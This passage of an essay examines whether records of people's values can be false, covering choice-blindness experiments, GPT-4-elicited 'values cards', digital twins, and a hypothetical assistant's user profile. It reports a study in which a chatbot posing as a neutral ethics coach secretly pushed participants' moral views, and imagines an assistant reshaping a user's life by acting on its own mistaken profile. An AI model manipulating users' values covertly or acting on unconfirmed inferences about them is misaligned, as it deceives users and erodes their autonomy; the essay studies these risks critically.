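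The evidence about reasons is also weaker than it first appears. The experimenters chose at random who had to give reasons, but they did not control which false answers participants accepted. People who had to explain themselves corrected slightly more answers, so those who still accepted one may already have held weaker views. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, being asked for reasons made a difference of only about 3 points, which may be due to chance. People who defended a false answer for longer did not shift more either.

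However, among people who eventually corrected an answer, those who had spent longer on it shifted further towards the false position. The researchers had the impression that these people often began to argue for the displayed answer before realising it was wrong. Some of those arguments may have continued to influence them after the correction.

### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

All these detection rates depend on people saying that something is wrong. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice a change but don't report it. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, and 23 others to choose between faces. They swapped the chosen picture in eight of thirty trials, measured the participants' pupils, and asked them at the end which choices the computer had swapped.

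People shown the colour photographs pointed out 56% of the swaps during the experiment. Afterwards, they identified more than four fifths of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and they rarely picked an unswapped pair. Nine of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at pictures they had chosen, including when they didn't report the swap.

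The results for faces were less clear. Participants' pupils reacted similarly, but afterwards they could identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Because faces are hard to remember, participants may have noticed more at the time. But wider pupils indicate surprise or effort, and don't prove that participants knew what was wrong.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested detection with longer texts. He asked 50 people online to compare pairs of chatbot answers, a task that AI companies use to train their systems. In 200 trials, he presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked why they had preferred it. They detected only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus, and rejected one that said Lucifer was itself a planet. When shown the rejected answer as their choice, the participant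 praised it as "specific and accurate".

Here too, some people seem to have known more than they reported. Nine participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Others gave justifications that fitted their original answer, not the one on the screen.

So we can't assume that everyone who accepts an altered record believes it. Some people are being polite or suspect the equipment is faulty. Grassi and colleagues grant that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use magic tricks, and they didn't test political opinions. The tablet in the Swedish experiment had a button for corrections, which should have made it less awkward to object.

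Politeness also doesn't explain the lasting shifts well. Someone who had noticed the change and privately kept her view could have marked her original answer again a week later, unless she wanted to look consistent with the recorded one. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure may notice a swap and knowingly change their minds. If so, the altered record would still have changed their views, but without giving them a false belief about the past.

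### Was there a view to get wrong?

The British psychologist Nick Chater draws a more radical conclusion from such findings in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that when people are asked for their opinion, they improvise an answer instead of consulting a hidden store of beliefs and motives. They then mistake that answer for a report of something that was already there. On this view, the woman in the park had no settled attitude to surveillance for the altered survey to misrepresent. She produced one opinion when she filled in the form and another when she had to defend the reversed statement.

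The alternative is that she did have an attitude, the altered survey misreported it, and accepting the survey changed that attitude. On either view, the survey misreported her answer, since she had written a 9 beside "forbidden". The views differ on whether it also misreported her attitude.

The shift alone can't settle whether self-interpretations can be more or less accurate, because people's reports can also shift when there is a fact to get right. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the experimenters then altered some of their answers. When people accepted the altered answers, their later reports of what they remembered changed too, even though the film had shown particular events and they had seen them.

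Strandberg and colleagues' results for unaltered answers are more informative. If people made up their answers from nothing each time, these should have varied a good deal over the week. On average they hardly changed, and only 12% in the first experiment and 17% in the second ended up on the other side of the midpoint. The average could hide individual changes in opposite directions, and some participants may have remembered what they had marked. But remembering a form can't explain why people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades in a study that Strandberg and colleagues cite.

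People were also better at catching changes to views they held with confidence. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the altered answers they corrected and 58 for those they accepted. This difference is less surprising if they already had views of different strengths than if they improvised their confidence ratings, as Chater thinks people improvise their opinions.

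The size of the shift also suggests that participants had earlier views. Someone without one would have only the record to go on, so we would expect her to adopt it completely. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants instead combined the false answer with a trace of their original one, giving each about equal weight. The average doesn't prove that each person did this, since some may have adopted the false answer completely while others returned to their original one. But even then, those who returned to it must have retained some of their earlier view.

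Finally, the shifts shrank over the following week, although nobody had told the participants about the trick. Their friends, usual news and other political opinions may have drawn them back toward their earlier views. The Argentine participants were also less confident in the false answers, even though they didn't know the answers were false, which suggests that an earlier view was still affecting them. Huck felt a stronger form of this resistance when he tried to give Jim up.

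Chater can answer much of this. He thinks each new thought draws on memories of earlier ones, so people don't improvise at random. Someone who has often argued against surveillance will probably do so again, and if a false record misleads her for a day, her older habits may then return.

This is plausible, but it still allows a record of her views to be false. If her past thoughts make it predictable that she will oppose surveillance when asked, that is a fact about her before the survey, and a record that she supports surveillance is false. Chater may still be right that this fact consists in habits and memories rather than a stored opinion. His view threatens accuracy only where a person's past doesn't favour any particular answer.

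Many of Wu's participants may have had no definite preference to misreport. They agreed with earlier judges of the same chatbot answers only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg considered a similar explanation of their results, that people don't really hold an opinion if they don't notice its reversal. They were reluctant to accept this because it would imply that half the Swedish population has no articulated views on the most visible moral questions of the day.

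### Opinions and values

Most of the political opinions in these experiments are not values in Taylor's sense, because few people would think less of themselves if, for example, they stopped wanting the state to run the schools. Some of the moral principles in the park survey come closer, but nobody tested whether accepting the reversed versions had a lasting effect. Strandberg and colleagues say it is not yet known whether people could, for example, become more altruistic by adopting a false belief about their values and arguing for it.

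Grassi and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants detected almost all the altered answers to a questionnaire about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. It is presumably hard to persuade someone who has never cheated that she has just admitted to it. People may also be more resistant to a false record of values they have acted on for years.

The experiments were also very brief. Participants saw each false answer once, and most of those in the week-long study were in their early twenties. Immediate effects don't always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people liked a rejected picture more just after seeing it presented as their choice, but the effect was gone a week later. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) claims only that false feedback made people see themselves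 as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily".

A person who accepts a description of her values usually has much longer to live with it. She may repeat it to herself and others, which could strengthen its effect, or her family may tell her that it doesn't sound like her. She may also act differently, as the woman did when she began to ask her father about his brother. Strandberg and colleagues recorded only what people marked on a scale, so we don't know whether anyone acted differently that week.

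## Values cards: a chatbot writes down what people value

In the Lund experiments, the researchers could tell that a record was false by comparing it with the person's first answer. This is harder when an interviewer helps someone put a value into words for the first time and then writes it down for her. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, interview 500 Americans and write a "values card" describing what each person valued. The aim was to find values that could guide a chatbot's answers to difficult questions, and the paper's idea of a value is based on Taylor's.

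### From an opinion to a card

Each participant chose one of three questions that somebody might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who spends all his time at his computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used when they stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The participant then told the interviewing chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

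People usually responded with a rule, a goal or a slogan. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to find the value behind these answers by asking what the person pays attention to when she makes such choices herself. If she offered a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects. If she found this hard to answer, it could ask about a time when she had lived by the value, or about someone she admired for it.

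The chatbot asked about attention because Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone who wants to catch up with an old friend over dinner looks for a restaurant that is open and where they can talk intimately, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes. A value is a set of such criteria that people often use together, and they consider attending to them part of living well. This is close to Taylor's strong evaluation, but a little broader. A woman may think noticing the light on her morning walk is part of living well without thinking she would be a worse person if she stopped caring about it.

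GPT-4 then used the interview to write a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied. Ninety-seven percent received a card, and half of them finished the whole process within 15 minutes.

### Why list what people attend to?

Klingefjord and colleagues use three cards for honesty to show how different the values covered by a single word can be. One honest person looks for ways the limits of her methods cast doubt on her claim. Another looks for phrasings that her listener won't misinterpret. A third pays attention to sensations in her body to judge whether she fully endorses what she is saying.

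Records of people's choices have a different weakness, which is that they don't show why people chose as they did. Edelman (2021) had already made this the starting point of his work on values in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure, but a list of what she attends to might show the difference.

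These arguments seem right, and they bear on accuracy as well as usefulness. Hardly anyone can be wrong in saying that they value honesty. But if a card describes a woman as checking her bodily sensations before she speaks frankly, and she never does, the card is false. A detailed card can be wrong in more ways, so it is more informative if it is right.

However, *Rebuilding Society on Meaning*, a set of reading notes on Edelman's work, objects that detailed lists of this kind require more introspection and articulacy than preferences do, and are harder to verify. Schwitzgebel could not tell by introspection that he was angry about the dishes, so many people will presumably be unsure what they attend to when they choose. A much more fluent interviewer can easily supply an answer for them.

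### One woman's card

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one complete interview. The participant chose the question about a girl considering an abortion, and began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not go through with it. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder.

When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. Looking back, she thought about how others would feel, remembered how scared and worried she had been, and said she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions. Later she mentioned that she turns to the Bible for guidance. When the chatbot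 asked whether this made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, she answered yes to both in almost the same words.

GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed four things to attend to:

- situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing when the user keeps to religious principles
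- actions that fit the user's religious beliefs
- consequences of not adhering to those beliefs

The woman replied, "Yes exactly," as long as the user is a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the interview ended without a revised card.

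Her final yes is weak evidence that the card is accurate, partly because the assurance was misleading. In *OpenAI x DFT*, their first report on the project, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) say they want to make one model that works for people of all ideologies and cultures. If such a model followed her card with a Muslim user, it would do what she had twice refused to endorse.

The card also doesn't match what she said. It includes loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned, and leaves out her statements that life is sacred and that the baby feels pain. By Taylor's test, her belief that life is sacred is a good candidate for a value, since she seems to think less of her younger self for being ready to act against it.

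Klingefjord and colleagues nevertheless consider the interview a success, because it moved from an ideological statement to the things she pays attention to. They point out that people may adopt slogans for reasons unrelated to their values, such as peer pressure. Some participants surely do, but this woman described how she came to change her mind, and nothing in her story suggests that she was repeating a slogan to fit in.

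The format may be partly to blame. Edelman and Klingefjord concede that a rule doesn't always have a value underneath it, and say that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. The resulting card is usable but may leave out what she cares about most. *Part of Being*, a page from a course on writing such cards, tells students to make sure that the value isn't an internalized norm and that they aren't living by it out of fear. Someone who thinks that obeying God is good in itself may have trouble getting this onto a card. The woman's card probably fails the test anyway, since one item on it is the consequences of disobedience.

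### What the approval figures measure

In the survey that followed, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues offer this as evidence that the process is legitimate, meaning that people recognise and endorse the values it produces. Two comparison groups of 300 people gave lower ratings after deliberating on Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements. These ratings are a reasonable measure of legitimacy, since a process that people reject can hardly be legitimate. But someone can accept a card that wasn't true of her before the interview.

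Many participants may have approved a card written for someone else. The system made a card from each interview, but before showing it to the participant, it searched for similar existing cards and used a language model to judge whether any expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw the existing card instead. About 485 people got as far as a card, but the final collection contains only 85, so most of them must have shared a card first written for someone else. When the researchers asked about these substitutions, 95% said the shared card represented them well.

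These people may really have had the same values, or the cards may be so general that they suit almost anybody, as horoscopes do. Another result fits the second explanation. The researchers showed participants a mixture of cards from all three questions and asked which ones would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards for the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalize well to new situations. But if a card written for a question about riot weapons seems just as suitable for a girl considering an abortion, it may not contain much that could be false of the person who approves it.

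The survey also can't separate what participants valued before the interview from what they valued after it. According to Edelman and Klingefjord, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and people endorsed their cards even more than their own earlier answers. But they would have approved their cards whether the interview helped them see what had mattered to them all along or gave a definite form to a vague concern, as talking with her friend did for the woman who visits her father.

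Edelman and colleagues (2025) warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what people would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. Their warning is about methods that record values as unstructured text. But values cards also come from interviews with an AI system, and the system suggests most of the wording.

A chatbot instructed to change people's moral views can do so, and the changes can last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot, told to act as a neutral ethics coach, discussed an immoral event with each participant for about five minutes. It also had secret instructions to push low ratings of the event up and high ones down, mainly through questions and comparisons. Nobody told GPT-4 to push people towards particular values in the 2024 interviews,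 so it probably changed their values less. But it also worked by asking questions, and the researchers behind those interviews wanted it to lead people away from slogans.

### A man who gives up discipline

After finishing her card, each participant read three short stories related to her own concerns. In each, an invented person moved from a value on one card to a value on another, and the participant judged whether this person had become wiser. The researchers call a new value wiser than an old one in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there. This may be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

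One story describes a move from a card called "Inspiring Discipline" to one called "Igniting Curiosity". The first card lists role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from it. The second lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. To prepare the story, GPT-4 first wrote that both values were really about achievement and personal growth. It then described what the move had clarified and how each item on the first list would change.

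In the finished story, the narrator used to think discipline was the key to success. They forced themselves to keep to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy excited the narrator so much that they spent hours reading about it without effort. The narrator concluded that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom for situations where motivation is a problem.

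The researchers combined such judgements into a "moral graph". Each card is a point, and an arrow leads from one card to another if participants agree that the second is wiser in a certain context. Edelman and Klingefjord say they left out an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers varied too much. Of 71 candidate arrows with enough votes, they dropped only 2 for disagreement about direction. The graph in the 2024 paper has 85 cards and 100 arrows.

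To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that also score highly, so it can rank first without having the most direct votes. The card "Informed Autonomy" came up most often in interviews with women who had had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the graph brings out the values of people with relevant experience.

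### How far the arrows are Taylor's transitions

Klingefjord and colleagues identify one kind of arrow with what Taylor calls an epistemic gain, which a person makes if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. They have good reason to see a connection, because they, like Taylor, judge the step between two views without appealing to an ultimate standard. The people in their stories are invented, as are Taylor's Joe and Pete, but this isn't a serious objection because readers can still judge whether a step would be a gain if it happened as described.

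But a reader can't tell from a story whether anyone who holds the old value has made the mistake the story corrects. Joe's step was a gain because he really had been confused about love and resentment, whereas in the study GPT-4 invents the confusion. A man who asked for discipline may never have been exhausted by routines. He may think a boy should do his homework even when it's dull, and that learning to get through dull work is part of growing up. The story about astronomy wouldn't correct any mistake of his, because it replaces homework with a hobby the narrator already enjoys.

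The story also treats discipline as a means to achievement and growth. If the man wants it only as a means, it shouldn't have been on a values card by the researchers' definition. If he values it for itself, discovering that curiosity is a more enjoyable way to achieve things doesn't show that he was confused.

Pete's transition gave him a better understanding of what he had felt and valued, whereas a vote for "Igniting Curiosity" expresses the opinion that curiosity is a better value to choose by when motivation is a problem. That opinion may be correct even if "Inspiring Discipline" is a completely accurate description of what somebody values. So the arrows can rank the cards by wisdom without ranking them by accuracy.

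The study comes closer to Taylor when participants judge a move away from their own card, though it is not quite clear how many did so. Klingefjord and colleagues write in one place that they showed participants their card beside a wiser and a less wise neighbour, and that 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they write that 89% of people whose value ranked lower endorsed the winning value over their own. Edelman and colleagues later describe the 89% as the share who found both the process and the output fair. These are different claims, since someone can accept that her card lost fairly and still prefer it.

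Even a participant who endorses the winning value has not yet made Taylor's kind of transition. A father who reads about astronomy and votes for curiosity hasn't changed how he treats his son, and he may go back to discipline after a week of unfinished homework.

The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and they hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations. Edelman and Klingefjord also say that if AI systems are to extend the graph, it must be hard for them to produce good-sounding reasons for arbitrary moves. The researchers could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story for the opposite move. In such a story, a woman might follow her curiosity from the guitar to Italian to pottery and never get good at anything. Then a teacher makes her practise scales for twenty minutes a day, and by the summer she can play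 a whole piece, which pleases her more than any of her enthusiasms did. If one group read this story, another read the one about astronomy, and each called the change in its story a gain in wisdom, we would learn more from their votes about the stories than about the values.

### Checking a card against the person

Later work has developed the theory behind the cards more than the evidence for them. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues described such approaches as "still mostly theoretical". They reported the 2024 results again and listed as an open question whether values recorded this way can reliably guide AI systems in ways users would endorse. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a plan to fine-tune an open-source model next. He raised $5,550 for this.

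In 2023, he and Edelman had planned to check the cards more directly, by generating ChatGPT's answers from them and asking participants whether those answers expressed their values as they had meant them. This could expose mistakes that people miss when they read a list. If the Christian woman had seen ChatGPT encourage a Muslim user to stay faithful to Islam, she would probably not have approved the card.

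*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) reports a delayed test of a different method. The researchers used a role-playing game to find out what participants thought about privacy and had a language model predict their choices. A few days later, participants answered ten yes-or-no questions about everyday situations, such as finding a flyer outside a café with a QR code for a 50% discount. The researchers then compared the answers with the model's predictions. Values cards could be tested the same way if the predictions were specific enough to be wrong. It would also help to know whether a participant's own card predicted her answers better than a stranger's did.

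A participant's approval of her card would be more informative if she had to pick it out from other cards. The researchers could show each participant three cards without saying where they came from: one from her interview, one from the interview of somebody who had given a similar first answer, and one based on her own first answer alone. If people chose the card from their own interview only about a third of the time, their approval would give us no reason to think that the chatbot had learned anything about them in particular from the interview.

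None of this would show what a participant valued before the interview. That would require evidence the chatbot couldn't have influenced. Before the interview, participants could describe in their own words two occasions when they gave someone difficult advice, and what they considered. Readers who knew nothing about the interviews could then judge which of several cards best fitted each description. Participants might still misremember or flatter themselves.

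A second interview several weeks later could show whether a value lasts. A different interviewer should conduct it, because the same model might produce the same card by asking the same questions. Half the participants should not see their first card until after the second interview. If only those who had seen their card gave similar answers again, they might have learned the value from the card. If both groups did, it would be more likely that the first interview had identified something stable, though the interview itself could also have had a lasting effect.

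Two good interviewers might write different cards for the same person. If one had asked the Christian woman more about how frightened she was in college, she might have approved a card about compassion for people who are scared and alone. Another might have asked about the baby's soul and written a card about reverence for life. Both cards would have been based on what she said, and if she came to live by whichever one she received, the checks couldn't show that either was more accurate than the other. But they could count against "Religious Adherence", which left out both her compassion and her reverence for life.

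## An assistant's profile of its user: what would count as misrecording

The people who received values cards had agreed to an interview about their values and could ask for changes to the cards' wording. Many commercial chatbots now store information about their users and draw on it in later conversations, and a language model can infer a good deal about what a person cares about from a few months of requests for recipes and help with e-mails. A user who makes these requests hasn't agreed to an interview about her values, and if the inference is wrong, she may never find out, because nobody has to ask her to approve it.

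### A month of talking to Day

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how well a model makes such inferences and what people think of them. They recruited twenty people in their twenties, mostly students and young professionals, through personal and professional networks. The participants chatted with a bot called Day, whose instructions were to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values. On average they sent it about 160 messages over three and a half weeks, on subjects ranging from a rodeo to guilt about a PhD. They also filled in a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which uses 57 items to measure 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature. Each item describes someone who considers a particular thing important, and participants rate how much they are like that person from 1 to 6.

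A model then read each participant's conversations and answered the 57 items on her behalf. It matched her answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people who answered by rolling dice would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model had probably learned something. But some of the agreement means little. On the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model came within one point 75% of the time, yet it scored only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Presumably almost all these young people rated that freedom highly and so did the model, so it could come close to their answers without distinguishing those who cared about it most. Its highest score on the corrected measure was 0.48, for humility.

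In an interview afterwards, participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another, who is Korean, said Koreans tend to pick something in the middle, and she might answer more like the model if she tried again. So a participant's questionnaire answers are an imperfect standard too.

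Many of the complaints were about evidence. The model inferred that one man didn't care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It inferred that another didn't care about nature, although he had given himself the highest possible score and thought his remarks about meditation should have made this obvious. A woman had written that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model treated this private embarrassment as concern for her reputation and gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, with a displayed confidence of 95%. She had given herself a 3, because she doesn't much care what other people think of her.

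Not everyone stood by their own answer. One man gave himself a 5 for being the sort of person to whom his country's security matters, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read its explanation, that he didn't really think about such things, he replied, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues consider this a case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. He may have had an insight, since he also said that his chats had revealed a wish to be rich that he had been playing down. But the model had no evidence about his view of national security, because most people who want their country to be secure could chat with a friend for a month without mentioning it.

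Eighteen of the twenty participants agreed that a diagram of their conversations represented their values accurately. Yun and colleagues treat such ratings as evidence of how people saw the model's account, not of whether it was accurate.

### Comparing a profile with a person's own consistency

A profile can disagree with a person because it is wrong about her, or because she gives different answers on different days. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) allows for the second possibility. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and instructed it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the model matched the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. When asked again two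 weeks later, the people themselves repeated 81.25% of their answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85.

This baseline suits something that changes. If a woman changes a fifth of her answers within two weeks, even an exact copy of her first answers won't match a fifth of her second ones, and it would be unreasonable to count these as mistakes about her. We can also use the baseline without assuming that she has a fixed set of opinions, so even Chater, who thinks that people improvise their opinions, could accept the comparison.

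A profile can score above 1, however. Suppose that each time a woman is asked how she would rather spend a free Saturday, she has an 80% chance of saying "with my family" and a 20% chance of saying "alone". Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A profile that always says "with her family" will agree with 80% of her answers, so it scores 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. The profile matches her answers more often than they match each other because it records her usual preference, whereas any single answer may be an exception.

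A high score can also come from knowing what people of a certain kind usually say. When Park and colleagues told the model only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, it still scored 0.71. A later version of the paper reports 0.83 with the interview and 0.74 with demographic facts alone. The interview helped, but most of the score doesn't depend on it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the 85% figure concerns questionnaires and set tasks. It doesn't show whether a simulation would satisfy people who know the person well, or stay faithful to her over time.

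### What digital twins get right

Researchers now call a model that imitates a particular person a digital twin. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and preferences so that others could build and test twins. In early tests, the twins' answers to questions the researchers had held back were 88% as accurate as the participants' own answers when asked again.

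A much larger test was less encouraging. In 19 new studies, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as what they thought of hiring algorithms. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, random answers 0.629, and a model given no information about the person 0.734. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so adding hundreds of answers about someone's character and preferences made almost no difference.

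The extra information was more useful for telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. This correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. In one of their illustrations, two people rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels it more. This advantage matters little to a user reading her own profile, because she wants to know whether the profile is right about her.

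The twins also varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Yun and colleagues found a similar bias in their model, which overestimated how much participants cared about independence and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. When a profile is wrong about somebody, the error may well be toward the answers the model would give for anyone.

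Peng and colleagues mainly used a model from April 2025, though several others, including some newer ones, did no better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a similar result on another set of tests, where describing a person to an ordinary chat model did not improve its predictions about that person. An assistant with years of someone's conversations might do better than these twins, but the results are a reason not to assume that a detailed profile is accurate.

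### Frances's bad week

In one week, Frances's mother has a fall, her sister blames Frances for it, and her son's school suspends him. On Friday evening, Frances asks her assistant to help her get out of Sunday lunch at her sister's, and writes, "I just want to be left alone." The assistant drafts a polite excuse and adds "Values solitude above family" to its profile of her.

Misrecording means writing down, as a person's value, something that is false of her by a stated test at a stated time. We need to state the test and the time because the line about Frances could be wrong in several ways, and evidence that reveals one mistake may not reveal another.

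First, the line may misstate what Frances said. She didn't compare solitude with her family, or say anything about her life beyond that weekend. Anyone can check this by reading her message, if the assistant has kept it with its date. Yun and colleagues let participants click on a topic to see the parts of their chats behind it. If several readers who know nothing else about Frances agree that the line doesn't match her message, the line is wrong as a report of her words. It might still be a correct inference about her, so a profile should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred.

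The assistant may also have mistaken a passing want for a value. By Taylor's test, Frances values being alone only if she would think less of herself for ceasing to want it, and few people reproach themselves for wanting company again after a bad week. The assistant could ask her three weeks later, without showing her the line, whether she still wants more time alone and whether she would mind if she stopped wanting it. Both questions are necessary because a want, such as a liking for strong tea, can last for years without being a value. Yun and colleagues warn that a profile may record a temporary state, such as one participant's stress about exams, as a permanent trait, and that users may then come to see themselves that way.

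However, Frances may really value solitude. If she gets up at five every morning to have an hour to herself, and would feel she had let herself down if she stopped, then the assistant has found one of her values. The line could still have been false when it was written, because it ranks solitude above her family. To show that it was false, we need evidence the line can't have influenced, ideally from before that Friday. If she had given up a walking holiday the previous autumn to sit with her mother in hospital, that would count against the line.

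The assistant's own records are weaker evidence than their volume suggests. A participant in Yun and colleagues' study observed that if she kept telling the chatbot about her job, it would base its impression of her on that one part of her life. Similarly, Frances may write to her assistant about her family mainly when they are causing trouble.

People who know her could help correct for this. Guo, Ye and colleagues propose a similar check in *Individual Turing Test* for a model of a volunteer who contributed over ten years of private messages. The volunteer's acquaintances read several replies and try to pick the one that most plausibly came from the volunteer. Frances's friends could read several descriptions of what mattered to her that winter, without knowing which was the assistant's, and choose the best. It would be wise to ask others besides her sister.

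The line might instead have been true at first and gone out of date. Later evidence alone can't show this, because it would look the same if the line had never been true, but it helps to know how consistently Frances answers the same questions. Suppose that when the assistant writes the line, she answers twenty questions that make her choose between her family and time alone, and the line correctly predicts 16 of her answers. Two weeks later she gives the same answer to 17 of the questions. A year later she gives her original answer to only 11, and the line now predicts 9 correctly. Her answers have changed far more than they usually do within two weeks, so most of the line's new errors are due to a change in her. If the line had predicted only 9 correctly from the start and she had kept repeating 17 of her answers, it would have been wrong all along.

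The line may also be more precise than Frances's values are. "Above family" implies that she has an overall ranking, and she may never have made one. We can find out by asking her about many situations and varying the wording. If she always puts her son before a quiet evening when he is in trouble, but prefers a quiet evening to her sister's lunches, no single ranking fits her, though a longer description would. This mistake is easier to make with numbers. If her rating of how much solitude matters to her moves between 3 and 5 from one week to the next, a profile that gives it as 4.62 is misleadingly exact. Yun and colleagues' participants quickly noticed when the model had the right value but the wrong strength.

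### When the assistant makes its own record true

Finally, the line may have been false on that Friday and become true because the assistant acted on it. The assistant might draft refusals whenever an invitation arrives, suggest holidays for one and stop reminding Frances of birthdays. After a while her sister stops asking her to lunch, and Frances gets used to living without her family and comes to prefer it. A milder version could happen in ordinary conversation. Anthropic found that when users express certain values, its model Claude is disproportionately likely to mirror them, for instance by repeating "authenticity" to someone who has brought it up. Anthropic considers this entirely appropriate in some cases. But if an assistant keeps repeating a value that someone expressed on one bad evening, she may start to take it more seriously than she did then.

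It is hard to tell from one person's life whether this happens, so we would have to compare groups of users. A company could randomly decide which users see what their assistant has inferred about them, and which assistants may use those inferences. All users would answer the same questions about their values at the start, so that the company could check that the groups were alike, and again six months later.

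Suppose, with invented figures, that a company does this for users whose profiles say that they value solitude above family. After six months, the line is true of 30% of the users whose assistants neither showed it to them nor used it, 35% of those who only saw it, and 45% of those whose assistants used it without showing it. Seeing the line had a small effect, and the assistant's acting on it had a larger one. If the assistants' use of the line never stopped anyone from having this value, then a third of the users in the last group who have it (15 of the 45 percentage points) would not have had it otherwise. To find out whether Frances is one of them, we would have to look at when she changed, and whether she had started to withdraw from her family before the assistant began to refuse invitations for her.

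A company that checked only how well its profiles matched its users would miss all this. Its model would have learned nothing new about them, but the company would find that profiles in active use were right 45% of the time instead of 30%, and might conclude that the model understood people better.

### If she had not made up her mind

These tests assume that Frances valued something definite on that Friday. But she may have been wondering for months whether she was tired, or angry with her sister, or wanted to live differently. If so, in Moran's terms, she was asking a deliberative question about what to want, and the assistant treated it as a theoretical question that already had an answer.

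In that case the line was false when it was written, because she hadn't settled on putting solitude first. "Values family above solitude" would have been equally false. An accurate entry would have said that she was undecided and described what she was considering. Some things about her were still definite. "Doesn't care about her family" would have been false in a more straightforward way, since she would hardly have agonised for months over people she didn't care about.

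To recognise such a case, the assistant would need several answers from her before she had seen any description of herself. Suppose she leans towards solitude after a question about her sister and towards family after a question about her son, and her answers two weeks apart agree no more often than they would by chance. Then she has probably not made up her mind. She might just be answering carelessly, so we would also want to check that her answers on other subjects are steady.

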